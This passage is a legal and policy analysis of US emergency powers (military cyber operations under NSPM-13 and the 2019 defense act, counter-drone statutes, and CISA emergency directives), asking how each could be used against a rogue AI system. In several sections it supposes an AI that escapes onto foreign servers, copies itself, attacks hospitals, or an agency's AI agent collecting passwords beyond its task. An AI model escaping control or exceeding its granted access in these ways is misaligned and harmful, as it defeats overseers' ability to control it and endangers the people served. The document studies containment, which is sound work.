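The military wanted the delegation because it had changed its idea of what cyber forces were for. Under the new approach, called persistent engagement, Cyber Command acts against adversaries continuously, including on foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack. General Paul Nakasone, then its commander, argued that a force defending inside its own networks had already lost the initiative (quoted in Ney). The related phrase "defend forward" means disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict.

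Case-by-case approval fits this doctrine badly. An intelligence officer may learn on Monday that a hacking group is preparing an attack from a particular server, and the group may have moved by Thursday. An approval that names the server would then be out of date when it arrived. One that names the group, the permitted effects and the countries will last longer, but it leaves more to the judgment of the people carrying it out. The doctrine therefore needed both a faster process and broader permissions.

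Persistent engagement also weakens the usual case for acting without presidential approval, because continuous operations are planned campaigns. Some individual steps are urgent, but the decision to begin the campaign usually isn't, so a president could make it. Having the president approve each mission, rather than each step, is a reasonable compromise if the mission is specific enough for the president to know what he has approved.

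### The two provisions of the 2019 defense authorization act

The executive branch held that the president already had the constitutional power to order military cyber operations, and a 2011 law had affirmed that the Pentagon could conduct offensive ones at his direction. Section 1632 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 removed an obstacle to using that power in secret.

Under US law, a "covert action" is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. It requires a written finding by the president and notice to the intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but some officials had argued that secret cyber operations outside war zones were too new to count as traditional. According to *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018), this objection had restricted the Pentagon to operations it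 could conduct openly, from computers traceable to the United States. Section 1632 provides that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity if it belongs to one of several listed categories, such as defending against malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States.

According to *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022), a handbook by military lawyers, the section denies the intelligence agencies "the ability to object to and possibly thwart" such operations. That slightly overstates the effect. The agencies lost a legal argument that could stop even a sensible operation, but they can still object on practical grounds.

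Section 1642 deals with particular adversaries. Its text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*.

- The trigger is a finding that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. Attempts to influence elections count.
- The "National Command Authority" makes the finding. Chesney takes this to mean the president together with the defense secretary.
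- They may then authorize the secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.
- The action must take place in foreign cyberspace.

Chesney called this a possible "mini-cyber AUMF", after the authorizations for use of military force that Congress passes before some wars. It gives Congress's approval in advance, but it is not a complete standing authorization, because someone at the top must still make the finding and then give permission to act. Chesney also thought it might be legally unnecessary, since the executive branch already claims most of this power. Its practical value was political. Congress had grown frustrated with weak responses to foreign hacking under two presidents and was telling the executive branch it would support stronger ones.

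Neither provision dealt with a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law exempts authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention the military. Ney argued that Congress never meant it to restrict properly authorized military operations abroad against foreign actors, and Chesney agreed, though he called the law poorly drafted. The argument is convincing for a Russian military server but weaker for a machine in Ohio, or for an American company's AI that has escaped onto one. A drafter who wants to cover these domestic cases should write a military exemption into the law.

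### What the operations achieved

Officials have said the new system works but have published little evidence. Schneider told an audience in 2019 that it had produced "operational success" but gave no figures. Most of what the public knows about individual operations comes from press reports citing anonymous officials.

In the first well-known case, Cyber Command reportedly cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access around the 2018 midterm elections. The agency was a St. Petersburg "troll farm" that had posed as Americans online during the 2016 election. The operation was narrow and had a fixed deadline, so it suited a delegation covering time-sensitive missions. The Washington Post reported that the interruption lasted only days. A Russian news site linked to the agency said the attack had damaged some equipment but failed to stop the agency's work. No one has shown that the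 operation changed what voters saw.

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Cyber Command attacked computers belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times reported that the operation had wiped a database used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran was still trying to recover the data two months later. This is some of the better evidence that a cyber operation can have a lasting effect. But Trump reportedly approved the operation himself, on the day he called off an airstrike, so it shows little about the delegation.

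The operation against TrickBot in the fall of 2020 is the most useful case for thinking about rogue AI. TrickBot was a network of at least a million infected computers that criminals rented out, and officials feared someone would use it to disrupt the election. According to press reports, Cyber Command sent the infected machines false instructions that cut them off from the criminals' control servers. Microsoft was separately using a court order to take down servers. The operators rebuilt part of the network and stayed in business for more than a year. Officials had reportedly expected only a temporary disruption, which was enough to get past election day.

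The infected machines had innocent owners, as a runaway AI's servers probably would. Cyber Command could reach them all at once by imitating the central controller that the malware took commands from. An AI agent that makes its own decisions on each machine may have no such controller. Disconnecting it would then require finding every copy or getting help from the companies that own the machines.

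The targets have since become more varied. Nakasone acknowledged in 2021 that the military had acted against ransomware groups, and in 2022 that it had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, credited Cyber Command with supporting the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In those two cases the cyber operations were part of larger attacks ordered by the president. These cyber operations resemble one in Iraq in 2017 that Ney described, in which US forces disrupted communications at an enemy command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that US forces had not known about, which exposed those sites to airstrikes.

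These cases suggest that Cyber Command can interrupt an adversary for days or weeks, and sometimes longer if it destroys data the adversary had not backed up. There is no public comparison of approval times before and after 2018, so there is no way to measure how much the delegation itself contributed. Interrupting a rogue AI for a few days could be valuable if someone used the time to revoke its credentials and find its copies, but otherwise the AI would probably return.

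### The review and the second Trump term

The Biden administration began an interagency review of NSPM-13 in 2022. Its National Security Council reportedly objected that no other weapon could be used outside combat without White House approval (PubKGroup, *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*). Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, urged the president to keep the memorandum, arguing that it balanced delegation with accountability and gave the military the speed it needed to deter Russia (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). In November 2022, CyberScoop reported that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. The Congressional Research Service still described NSPM-13 as the governing policy in December 2025.

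The second Trump administration has not announced a replacement, but it could have made changes that the public has not seen. One of the president's first eight national security memoranda was still secret when EPIC compiled its list in October 2025, and its subject is unknown. The direction of policy is clearer. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that officials previewing a new Pentagon cyber strategy described an emphasis on offensive operations and AI. A month earlier, the administration had announced a program to give vetted private companies a more active role against foreign cybercriminals.

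A delegation can also slow operations down. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth reportedly ordered Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia for one day, though the Pentagon reportedly denied it. If the report was right, the official who could approve operations without the White House could also halt them, and Congress had to ask whether he had. An authorization meant for emergencies should therefore specify who can suspend it, for how long, and whom they must tell.

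### Arguments over the delegation

Critics warned that quicker approval would lead to reckless attacks and start conflicts with foreign governments. Supporters can answer that the delegation reportedly excludes anything amounting to a use of force, and that years of operations have not produced a known military clash. But Ney himself cautioned that the target state may see an operation differently from the American lawyers who cleared it. Years without a known clash are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The opposite claim, that offensive operations deter attacks, is not much better supported. Schneider doubted that Vladimir Putin would "roll up his cyber tools" because the United States had bigger ones.

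A cyberattack can ruin an intelligence source. If the CIA is secretly reading messages on a server, wiping the server cuts off that access and may reveal the intrusion. PPD-20 required officials to weigh that loss, and critics feared that NSPM-13 would let the Pentagon sabotage other agencies' work. Having one officer lead both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency partly addresses this problem, because that officer sees both sides of many such conflicts. A 2022 study for the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence reportedly favored keeping that arrangement. The arrangement does less to protect the CIA or the FBI, whose sources the officer may not know about. A fast check for conflicting operations, with a deadline for objections, would protect those sources better than a veto with no time limit.

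**Foreign partners.** The Glowing Symphony dispute would arise again with any target on rented servers. Asking each host government first could take days, and the plan might leak. If the United States acted without asking, it could lose the help of a government whose police and companies it would need soon afterward. PPD-20's self-defense exception lets the United States act first and give notice afterward. This is a workable middle course, but it would work better if partners had agreed to it beforehand.

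The National Security Council's reported comparison with other weapons is only partly right. A ship's captain may already fire in self-defense without calling the White House, but the captain is responding to a threat to the ship, while Cyber Command may be starting a fight on another country's territory, for reasons the public will not learn for years. A draft executive order that would have had the Pentagon seize voting machines in 2020 also reportedly referred to the memorandum. Trump never signed the order, but the draft shows how officials can try to use a secret grant of power for purposes nobody discussed when it was written. The best protection is to describe the mission narrowly. Officials write the description beforehand, so it causes no delay in an emergency.

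### Whether section 1642 could reach an AI that belongs to no state

The section could not cover an AI acting by itself, because it requires a finding that one of four governments is *conducting* the campaign. If Chinese intelligence stole a model and directed it against American power companies, China would be conducting the attacks and the AI would be its tool. If a model built by a Chinese company escaped and attacked the same power companies by itself, the finding would be false, regardless of where the model was built or where its servers were. A government that knew about the model and refused to stop it would be a harder case, but tolerating an attack is still different from conducting one.

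Congress has since widened the list, but the additions don't cover software that acts for nobody. A 2022 provision covers campaigns by any "foreign power" against the government or critical infrastructure. That term comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and includes foreign governments, organizations they direct, international terrorist groups and a few similar bodies. A 2023 provision covers Mexican criminal organizations.

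| Authority | Whose conduct it covers | Who decides | Could it cover an AI that no state or group directs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 emergency action (rescinded in 2018) | Anyone's | The defense secretary or another department head | Yes, if the danger met the self-defense test |
| General cyber authority, as amended by section 1632 | Anyone's; foreign powers are one example | Whoever has proper authorization | Probably, but it gives no permission in advance |
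| Section 1642 | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | The president and defense secretary | No |
| 2022 provision | Any foreign power | The president | No |
| 2023 provision | Mexican criminal organizations | The defense secretary | No |

The gap in section 1642 does not prohibit action against other threats. The general statute, in the second row, directs the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations to defend the country when "appropriately authorized," including in response to a foreign power. The word "including" leaves room for other threats, and section 1642 provides that it does not limit the secretary's other authority. The reported operation against TrickBot, a criminal network, fits this reading. A president who learned tonight that a rogue AI was attacking hospitals from servers abroad could very likely order Cyber Command to act. But the order would have to come from the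 president, whose lawyers would have to work out the legal basis that night.

To avoid that, the president could delegate a rogue AI mission now, under NSPM-13 or a successor. The classified text may or may not allow it. The delegation would need a trigger based on danger, as PPD-20's was, because there would be no adversary to name. It would also have to handle the list of countries differently, because planners can guess where Russian military hackers will rent servers, but an AI looking for spare computing power might turn up almost anywhere. A default rule for unlisted countries, such as permission for brief and reversible effects with immediate notice to the host government, would be more useful than a long list.

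Even with legal permission, Cyber Command would still need a way into the machines. PPD-20 warned that an offensive operation can take considerable time and effort if the access and tools for the target do not already exist. The military can spend months preparing access to a known adversary's network, but it would not have that time for a server that an AI rented hours earlier. The company that rented out the server, however, would already have an administrator's password.

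## Lifting the criminal law for named agencies: the counter-drone statutes

Congress has passed three statutes that let named departments track, jam, seize and destroy drones inside the United States. Each contains a carve-out, a clause that exempts officials from laws that would otherwise make these actions crimes. Congress has never given the military such an exemption from the federal hacking law.

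### Why stopping a drone can be a crime

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft. Suppose that in 2017 an FBI agent at a stadium saw one heading for the stands. Following it on radar would have been fairly safe legally, because radar does not read communications. Almost anything else risked breaking a criminal law. In a joint advisory for local police and private companies, FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020) later explained these risks. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio. DOJ and DHS are the Justice and Homeland Security departments.)

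| What the agent does | Law the agent might break |
|---|---|
| Records signals between the drone and its controller | The Pen/Trap Statute for addressing data, or the Wiretap Act for content |
| Jams its satellite navigation | The ban on interfering with satellite transmissions |
| Hacks into its control link | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Takes over the flying | The Aircraft Piracy Act |
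| Nets it or shoots it down | The Aircraft Sabotage Act |

The computer-crime and satellite laws exempt lawfully authorized police work, and officers can record signals under a court order. But a Pen/Trap order requires an ongoing criminal investigation, and drafting the application can take longer than the drone's flight. The advisory mentions no police exception for damaging an aircraft.

An executive order could not have solved the agent's problem, because only Congress can change a criminal statute. The president could promise not to prosecute, but shooting down the drone would still be a crime, and a later administration would not have to keep the promise. In June 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to do more about drones. A month later, Torphy and Hardee (2025), testifying for the FBI and the Justice Department, still called the 2018 statute critical to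 their work. Government lawyers might argue that Congress never meant these laws to bind officers on duty, but the agent would face charges if a court disagreed.

### Section 124n, clause by clause

The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 created the exemption for the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, as section 124n of title 6. The U.S. Code (2023) contains the exemption's original terms, except for a later end date.

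The secretary of homeland security and the attorney general hold the power. They could pass it to employees whose duties include protecting people, facilities or assets, but not to contractors or local police. For those employees, the statute sets aside the six laws in the table. Every other criminal law still applies, so an agent who took a bribe to ground a competitor's drone could still be prosecuted for bribery.

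Drafters who list laws by name can overlook one. The advisory also warns about a law against obstructing military and civil-defense communications, which is not on the list. Congress also did not set aside the licensing requirement for radio transmitters. According to the FCC (2026), local police who now have similar powers still need its authorization before they operate a counter-drone system that emits radio waves. A 2025 congressional bill to give the State Department its own exemption added another communications law to the list. An undated draft for the homeland security and justice departments, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, would have avoided most such gaps by setting aside the whole federal criminal code, including laws unrelated to drones.

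The two departments could act against a drone that posed a "credible threat" to the safety or security of a covered facility or asset. Congress let the department heads define that term in consultation with the secretary of transportation, so the departments using the power also decided what counted as a threat.

The rules on covered sites were stricter. A site had to be in the United States and serve a listed mission, such as guarding federal courts and prisons, securing the border or protecting major events. A governor could also ask for help at a mass gathering, for a limited time and place. The department had to assess the site as high-risk and a potential target, though the law presumes the high risk for Secret Service protection and major events. The assessment had to consider air traffic, nearby buildings and wireless interference, among other things. Officials therefore did much of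 the deliberating before any drone appeared, which is the main reason agents could then act quickly.

At a covered site, agents may take six kinds of action:

- detect and track the drone without consent, including by intercepting its control signals
- warn its operator
- disrupt control of it, for example by jamming
- take control of it
- confiscate it
- use reasonable force, if necessary, to disable, damage or destroy it

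The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but agents do not have to try the steps in order. Each action must be necessary, which should rule out shooting down a drone when a warning would turn it around.

The departments must test their equipment before using it and develop their methods with the Department of Transportation. They must coordinate with the FAA whenever an action might affect aviation safety. The statute sets no deadline for this coordination and names no one to settle a disagreement.

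Agents may intercept communications only as far as an authorized action requires. They must delete the records within 180 days, unless they need the records for an investigation, a continuing security operation or a lawsuit, or another law requires keeping them. The departments brief Congress twice a year on what they did, including any harm to people or private property. The section does not provide for a judge to review an action or for agents to notify someone whose signals they intercepted.

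Finally, the sunset would have ended the whole power in October 2022, four years after it began.

### The defense and energy versions

The Pentagon's older exemption, section 130i of title 10, dates from 2016. The text in force before December 2025 set aside the whole criminal code and the aircraft piracy law. Congress then narrowed the exemption to the same six laws that section 124n lists. The current U.S. Code text, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, also has some safeguards that the homeland version lacks. Troops must give due consideration to warning or identifying the operator first, when practicable, and people can file claims for lost property or injury.

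The Energy Department's version is far shorter. In December 2025, Congress moved it from section 2661 of title 50 to the U.S. Code section titled *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*.

| | Homeland security and justice | Defense | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws set aside | Six, by name | The same six | All of the criminal code |
| Sites | High-risk sites tied to listed missions; broader since 2025 | Sites tied to nuclear, missile defense, space and other listed missions | Nuclear weapons laboratories, plants and related facilities |
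| Limit on keeping communications | 180 days, with exceptions | 180 days, with exceptions | None in the section |
| Reporting | Briefings to Congress twice a year | Public reports and reports to Congress | None in the section |
| End date | September 30, 2031 | December 31, 2030 | None |

Energy's section sets aside the whole criminal code, but that does not cover the aircraft piracy law, which is in title 49. The section therefore permits guards to seize control of a drone without setting aside the law against doing so. This gap may be harmless, because piracy requires wrongful intent and a guard acting under a statute is very unlikely to have it. Still, a drafter who sets aside a whole title has to check each permitted act against the laws in other titles.

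### Short renewals and the extension to local police

Willoughby (2025) told the Senate in *Securing the Skies* that the homeland security department had deployed counter-drone equipment nearly 1,500 times since 2019. Witnesses at the same hearing said the FBI had supported 80 missions that detected more than 1,200 unlawful flights, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. These figures don't show how many drones agents stopped. Senators also cited an estimate of 90,000 special events a year, far more than federal teams could cover.

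Congress meanwhile extended the power for short periods. Senator Chuck Grassley told the U.S. Senate hearing that there had been eight extensions, while the notes in the current U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* list nine between December 2022 and March 2025. One added only five weeks. Witnesses complained that the short extensions made it hard to plan, train people and buy equipment. Letting a carve-out lapse is unusually serious, because an agent who jams a drone the day after it expires may be committing a crime.

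In December 2025 Congress extended the federal counter-drone power to 2031 and widened it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), federal agents may now act to protect covered sites and whenever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. Contractors and deputized officers can also take part.

The same law, the SAFER SKIES Act, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies a power of their own until the end of 2031. Governors had wanted this for years because, as the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* put it, federal law had hindered them from acting. Congress set aside the same six federal laws for local agencies, along with state and local laws, but attached tighter conditions:

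- Officers need federal training and certification before they jam, take over or destroy a drone.
- They may use only technology on a federal list.
- They must report within 48 hours of stopping a drone.
- Anyone who knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 or suspension of the power. This penalty applies to federal agents as well.

An interim rule of July 2026 added a requirement for a signed plan for each operation, although a prison or power plant can have a standing plan for up to a year. Police must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system meant to stop drones, and their response must be proportionate to the threat. By July 1, the FBI's school in Alabama had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, so most police departments could not yet use the new power. The wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, has asked the FCC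 to reconsider four actions the agency took to support the program, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

### The World Cup and El Paso

The 2026 World Cup was the largest public test. A White House official said all 78 matches in the United States had counter-drone technology (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter restricted airspace and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Agents took some of the seized drones from people on the ground (ABC7 Los Angeles, *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup*, 2026), and the published totals do not separate these from drones stopped in flight. The FBI mentioned only "several arrests" (Shepardson, *US agencies have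 seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*, 2026), which suggests that most operators were careless rather than dangerous.

The worst known failures happened near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. The Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fire a high-energy laser at what officials believed was a Mexican cartel's drone, according to NPR (2026). A source told ABC News that the object was a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026), though Michigan Public (2026) later reported that the laser hit nothing. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the weapon on February 20, but sources told DW that the Army had gone ahead without FAA approval. Late on February 10, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around the city, then lifted it within hours.

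Two weeks later the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace.

The law already required coordination with the FAA in both cases, but it lacked a quick way to settle a disagreement, so the FAA used the power it had and grounded everyone else. A shared list of the government's own drones might have prevented the second mistake. In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that the safety assessment is now complete. In November, five departments signed an agreement under which the FAA will quickly review new systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter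 unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The departments did not publish the text.

### Civil-liberties objections

People use drones to film protests, police and disasters, so agents who can ground drones can also stop that filming. In *Federal Government Advises on Federal Laws Potentially Violated When Intercepting Drones* (2020), the privacy group EPIC called the 2018 authority broad and put the word "threats" in quotation marks. The departments defined that word themselves, and agents need no warrant to intercept a drone's signals.

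Willoughby replied that the Department of Homeland Security had carried out all its deployments without infringing anyone's First or Fourth Amendment rights, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. That may be true, but the department is judging its own work, and a person who never learns of an interception cannot challenge it. The limits in the statute are a better answer, because agents may intercept only what they need and must normally delete it within 180 days.

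The 2025 changes strengthened the objection. "Enforce the law" is a much broader ground for action than a credible threat to a particular site, and an agent might try to use it against a drone filming an arrest. The interim rule forbids local police to use their powers "solely" to interfere with First Amendment activity, so an officer with any second reason can avoid the ban. A more useful new duty requires the Pentagon to publish how many drones it acted against, whether it did so properly and, where it can readily tell, whether any were being used for protected activity.

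### What could be copied for AI systems

Someone drafting a similar power for AI systems could borrow several features:

- **Exemptions matched to acts.** Reading an AI agent's traffic could break the wiretap laws, and entering a server could break the computer-crime law. The drafter should name each law and then look for any the list has missed.
- **Preparation in advance.** Officials could train staff, test shutdown tools and approve year-long plans with data centers before an emergency.
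- **Fast notice to whoever can judge the side effects.** Police have five minutes to tell the FAA. An AI version would also need a shared list of government test runs, because AISI's agents could have looked rogue to another agency in July 2026.
- **Deletion and reporting deadlines.** The 180-day and 48-hour limits would work just as well for data taken from a server.
- **A sunset several years away.** Five weeks is too short to train anyone, and an accidental lapse would expose officials to prosecution.

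The counter-drone statutes' reliance on protected sites would not carry over to a rogue AI. A drone has to come close to a stadium to threaten it, so limiting agents to the airspace around the stadium limits whose property they can damage. Software attacking a hospital in Ohio may be running in Oregon, Ireland and Singapore at once, on machines that also handle payrolls and medical records for other customers. Congress could list the hospitals and power plants that officials may protect, but the list would not establish which machines they may act against.

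## Ordering government systems disconnected: emergency directives

An agency can legally disconnect its own servers, so the power to make agencies do so requires no exception to other laws, only an official who can order all of them at once. Since 2015, the secretary of homeland security has been able to do this for federal civilian agencies by issuing an emergency directive, a binding order to protect or disconnect their systems.

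### What the secretary can order

The secretary can issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially threatens an agency's information security, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. The secretary does not have to know who is responsible, or even that an attack has begun. In August 2025, for example, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies to deal with a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, although it did not know of anyone exploiting it.

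The secretary may order an agency head to take "any lawful action" with the affected system. A second statute delegates this power to CISA's director, who can issue an order without waiting for a cabinet member. An order binds civilian executive-branch agencies and covers systems that other organizations run for them. National security systems, including classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or military command, are exempt. So are other Pentagon and intelligence systems whose compromise would debilitate those agencies' missions.

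The secretary must give reasons and a duration, choose the least intrusive means, and immediately notify the agency and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The order must last for the shortest practicable period, though that rule seems to have had little effect. The oldest of the ten directives CISA retired in January 2026 dated from 2019 (HSToday, *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*). Congress gets a report each February. Agencies have to comply, but the section sets no fine for those that don't, and OMB can pressure them mainly through its influence over their technology budgets.

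If an order would probably be too slow, the secretary may use the department's own intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect agency systems. The secretary must first find that a threat is imminent and that the danger outweighs the likely side effects, and cannot delegate this decision. OMB and each affected agency's head and chief information officer must be notified beforehand, and Congress within seven days. This power therefore requires a more senior decision-maker and more notifications than an ordinary emergency directive, even though it is meant for more urgent cases. It also depends on tools authorized by a different statute, so anyone relying on it should check that the other statute is still in force.

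CISA also issues binding operational directives, which are just as mandatory but usually set longer-term rules. One from February 2026 gave agencies 12 to 18 months to replace routers, firewalls and similar devices that their makers no longer support, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). These directives must follow OMB's policies, and OMB can revise or repeal them if they do not. They can also deal with "exigent risks," so they overlap with emergency directives.

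### SolarWinds, Ivanti and the Cisco firewalls

Three cases show how quickly CISA can order equipment disconnected, and how long the intruders had already had.

| | SolarWinds (21-01) | Ivanti (24-01) | Cisco firewalls (25-03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions under way | By spring 2020 | Early December 2023 | By May 2025 |
| Public disclosure | December 13, 2020 | January 10, 2024 | September 25, 2025 |
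| Order to disconnect | The same day | January 31, 2024 | The same day |
| Deadline | Immediately, with a report by noon the next day | The end of February 2 | Immediately for compromised devices; September 30 for unsupported ones |

**SolarWinds.** Agencies used SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence had broken into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. The hackers later hid a back door in Orion's updates. CISA issued its emergency directive on a Sunday night, only the fifth the agency had issued, according to Defense One (2020).

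CISA's *ED 21-01* required agencies with the right experts to first copy the affected machines' memory as evidence. Every agency then had to disconnect or switch off the listed versions of Orion and block traffic to and from the machines that had run it. Each department's chief information officer had to attest by noon on Monday that this had happened. Five days later, CISA found that only some of the listed versions contained the back door. Agencies that had switched off clean copies had lost a monitoring tool in the middle of a spying campaign. The order was still reasonable, because CISA knew of no other defense that Sunday and agencies could switch Orion back on.

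Switching it back on took much longer. CISA's conditions, as they stood in January 2021, depended on what the intruder had done:

- Agencies that had never run an infected version could use Orion after updating it and tightening its security.
- Agencies that had run one, but could show that the intruder had gone no further, had to rebuild the system, change its passwords and update CISA first.
- Agencies where the intruder had gone further had to keep the machines disconnected until they had consulted CISA.

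In April 2021, CISA gave this last group until July 16 to finish removing the intruder. It sent them the detailed instructions privately, presumably to keep the Russians from reading them.

Disconnecting Orion did not remove an intruder who had already moved to other machines. In June 2021, several agencies still had work to do under the directive, according to the GAO report quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). Six agencies lacked the records to determine what had happened on their networks, and some had kept no logs. GAO also found that agencies were often slow to share information. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that CISA had been short of staff, secure space and backup communications during the response.

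Ivanti's Connect Secure devices let employees log in to an agency's network from outside. On January 19, 2024, nine days after the company disclosed two flaws in them, CISA ordered agencies to apply a temporary fix. Hackers found ways around it, so on January 31 CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect every device. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, install corrected software and replace the certificates, keys and passwords stored on it. The agency also had to assume that hackers had compromised the user accounts linked to the device.

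Hackers breached CISA itself after it had ordered agencies to apply the fix but before it ordered them to disconnect. Between January 23 and January 26, they used an Ivanti device to get into its system for chemical plant security assessments. The first order, which had seemed less intrusive, left the devices exposed for another 12 days.

In May 2025, government investigators asked Cisco for help with attacks on its firewalls. About four months later, CISA issued a directive giving agencies one day to collect memory records from internet-facing firewalls. Agencies had to disconnect any compromised device, leave it running to preserve evidence, and work with CISA to remove the intruder. They also had to permanently remove unsupported models by September 30, though an agency that could not do without one could explain why and submit a plan to retire it.

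That November, CISA reported that agencies had marked some devices as patched when they were running software that was still vulnerable. GAO had warned in 2020 that the department relied heavily on agencies' own reports and did not consistently check them. An official can sign a report quickly, but the signature shows only what the official believed, so CISA should itself test a sample of the most important devices.

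### The newest directives

CISA has kept using short deadlines. In October 2025 it issued an emergency directive after hackers working for a foreign government stole source code and information about flaws from F5, a network equipment company. According to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), the concern was that the stolen code could give the hackers a technical advantage. CISA acted on the theft without waiting for each agency to find an intruder, so the order could take effect before some attacks.

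On February 25, 2026, CISA ordered agencies to secure Cisco equipment that connects distant offices. Agencies had until the end of the next day to report an inventory and until 5 p.m. on February 27 to install updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider in its marketplace that evening, so agencies did not each have to question the same companies (FedRAMP, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). Two weeks later, CISA (2026) added further actions and another report.

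The inventory deadline points to a recurring weakness. An agency cannot disconnect a device it does not know it has, and it cannot easily take its first inventory in one night. Ordinary directives should require equipment lists well before anyone needs them.

Ordinary directives are also setting shorter deadlines. One from June 2026 requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for signs of a break-in. It does not bind contractors directly, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), so agencies have to review their contracts. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). But Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief, said on LinkedIn that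 he was "dubious" about a three-day deadline across more than a hundred agencies, CyberScoop reported. CISA set an even shorter deadline on Tuesday, October 27, giving agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

Hurried repairs can cause outages. In November the National Security Agency (NSA) lost service on a classified communications network, and the director of national intelligence linked the outage to work on patching PHP, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA's orders do not apply to that network, but civilian agencies face the same risk. A directive should therefore require these agencies to state beforehand which services would fail if they switched a system off,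 and how they would manage without it.

### National security systems

President Trump issued a separate memorandum, NSPM-12, on June 12, 2026, for the national security systems that CISA cannot reach. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to any agency that owns or operates such a system. These directives can also order "any lawful action," and they can cover systems that contractors run.

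The trigger is somewhat broader than CISA's. The director can act on a substantial threat to these systems or on intelligence that an adversary has the capability and intent to target them. The first ground would fit a rogue AI better, because its intent is hard to establish.

A committee with members from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA issues the longer-term directives. The memorandum also requires every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it each year. It set up a working group to decide which systems at civilian agencies belong on the list. Until an agency knows which of its systems are listed, it may not know whether to obey CISA or the NSA, and an intruder could be on both kinds of system at once. The two directors could avoid this problem by signing matching orders.

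The memorandum also bars measures that would impede military or intelligence activities. A commander who depends on an infected system could cite that clause against an order to disconnect it. The memorandum does not name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly, so the two sides might have to take it to the White House.

### Taking an AI agent off federal networks

CISA could use an emergency directive against an AI agent today. Suppose a civilian agency uses an agent to process benefit claims, and the agent starts collecting passwords it does not need. CISA's director could order the agency to revoke the agent's accounts, disconnect it, save its logs and keep it offline until CISA approved its return. The director would need to show a substantial threat to the agency's information, but not why the agent was collecting passwords or whether anyone was directing it. Since 2021 the Department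 of Homeland Security has also been able to search federal systems for threats without asking the agencies first, so it could look for copies of the agent at other agencies.

If a contractor ran the agent, the order would cover only the part of the contractor's system that served the agency. The contractor's other customers could keep using the same model.

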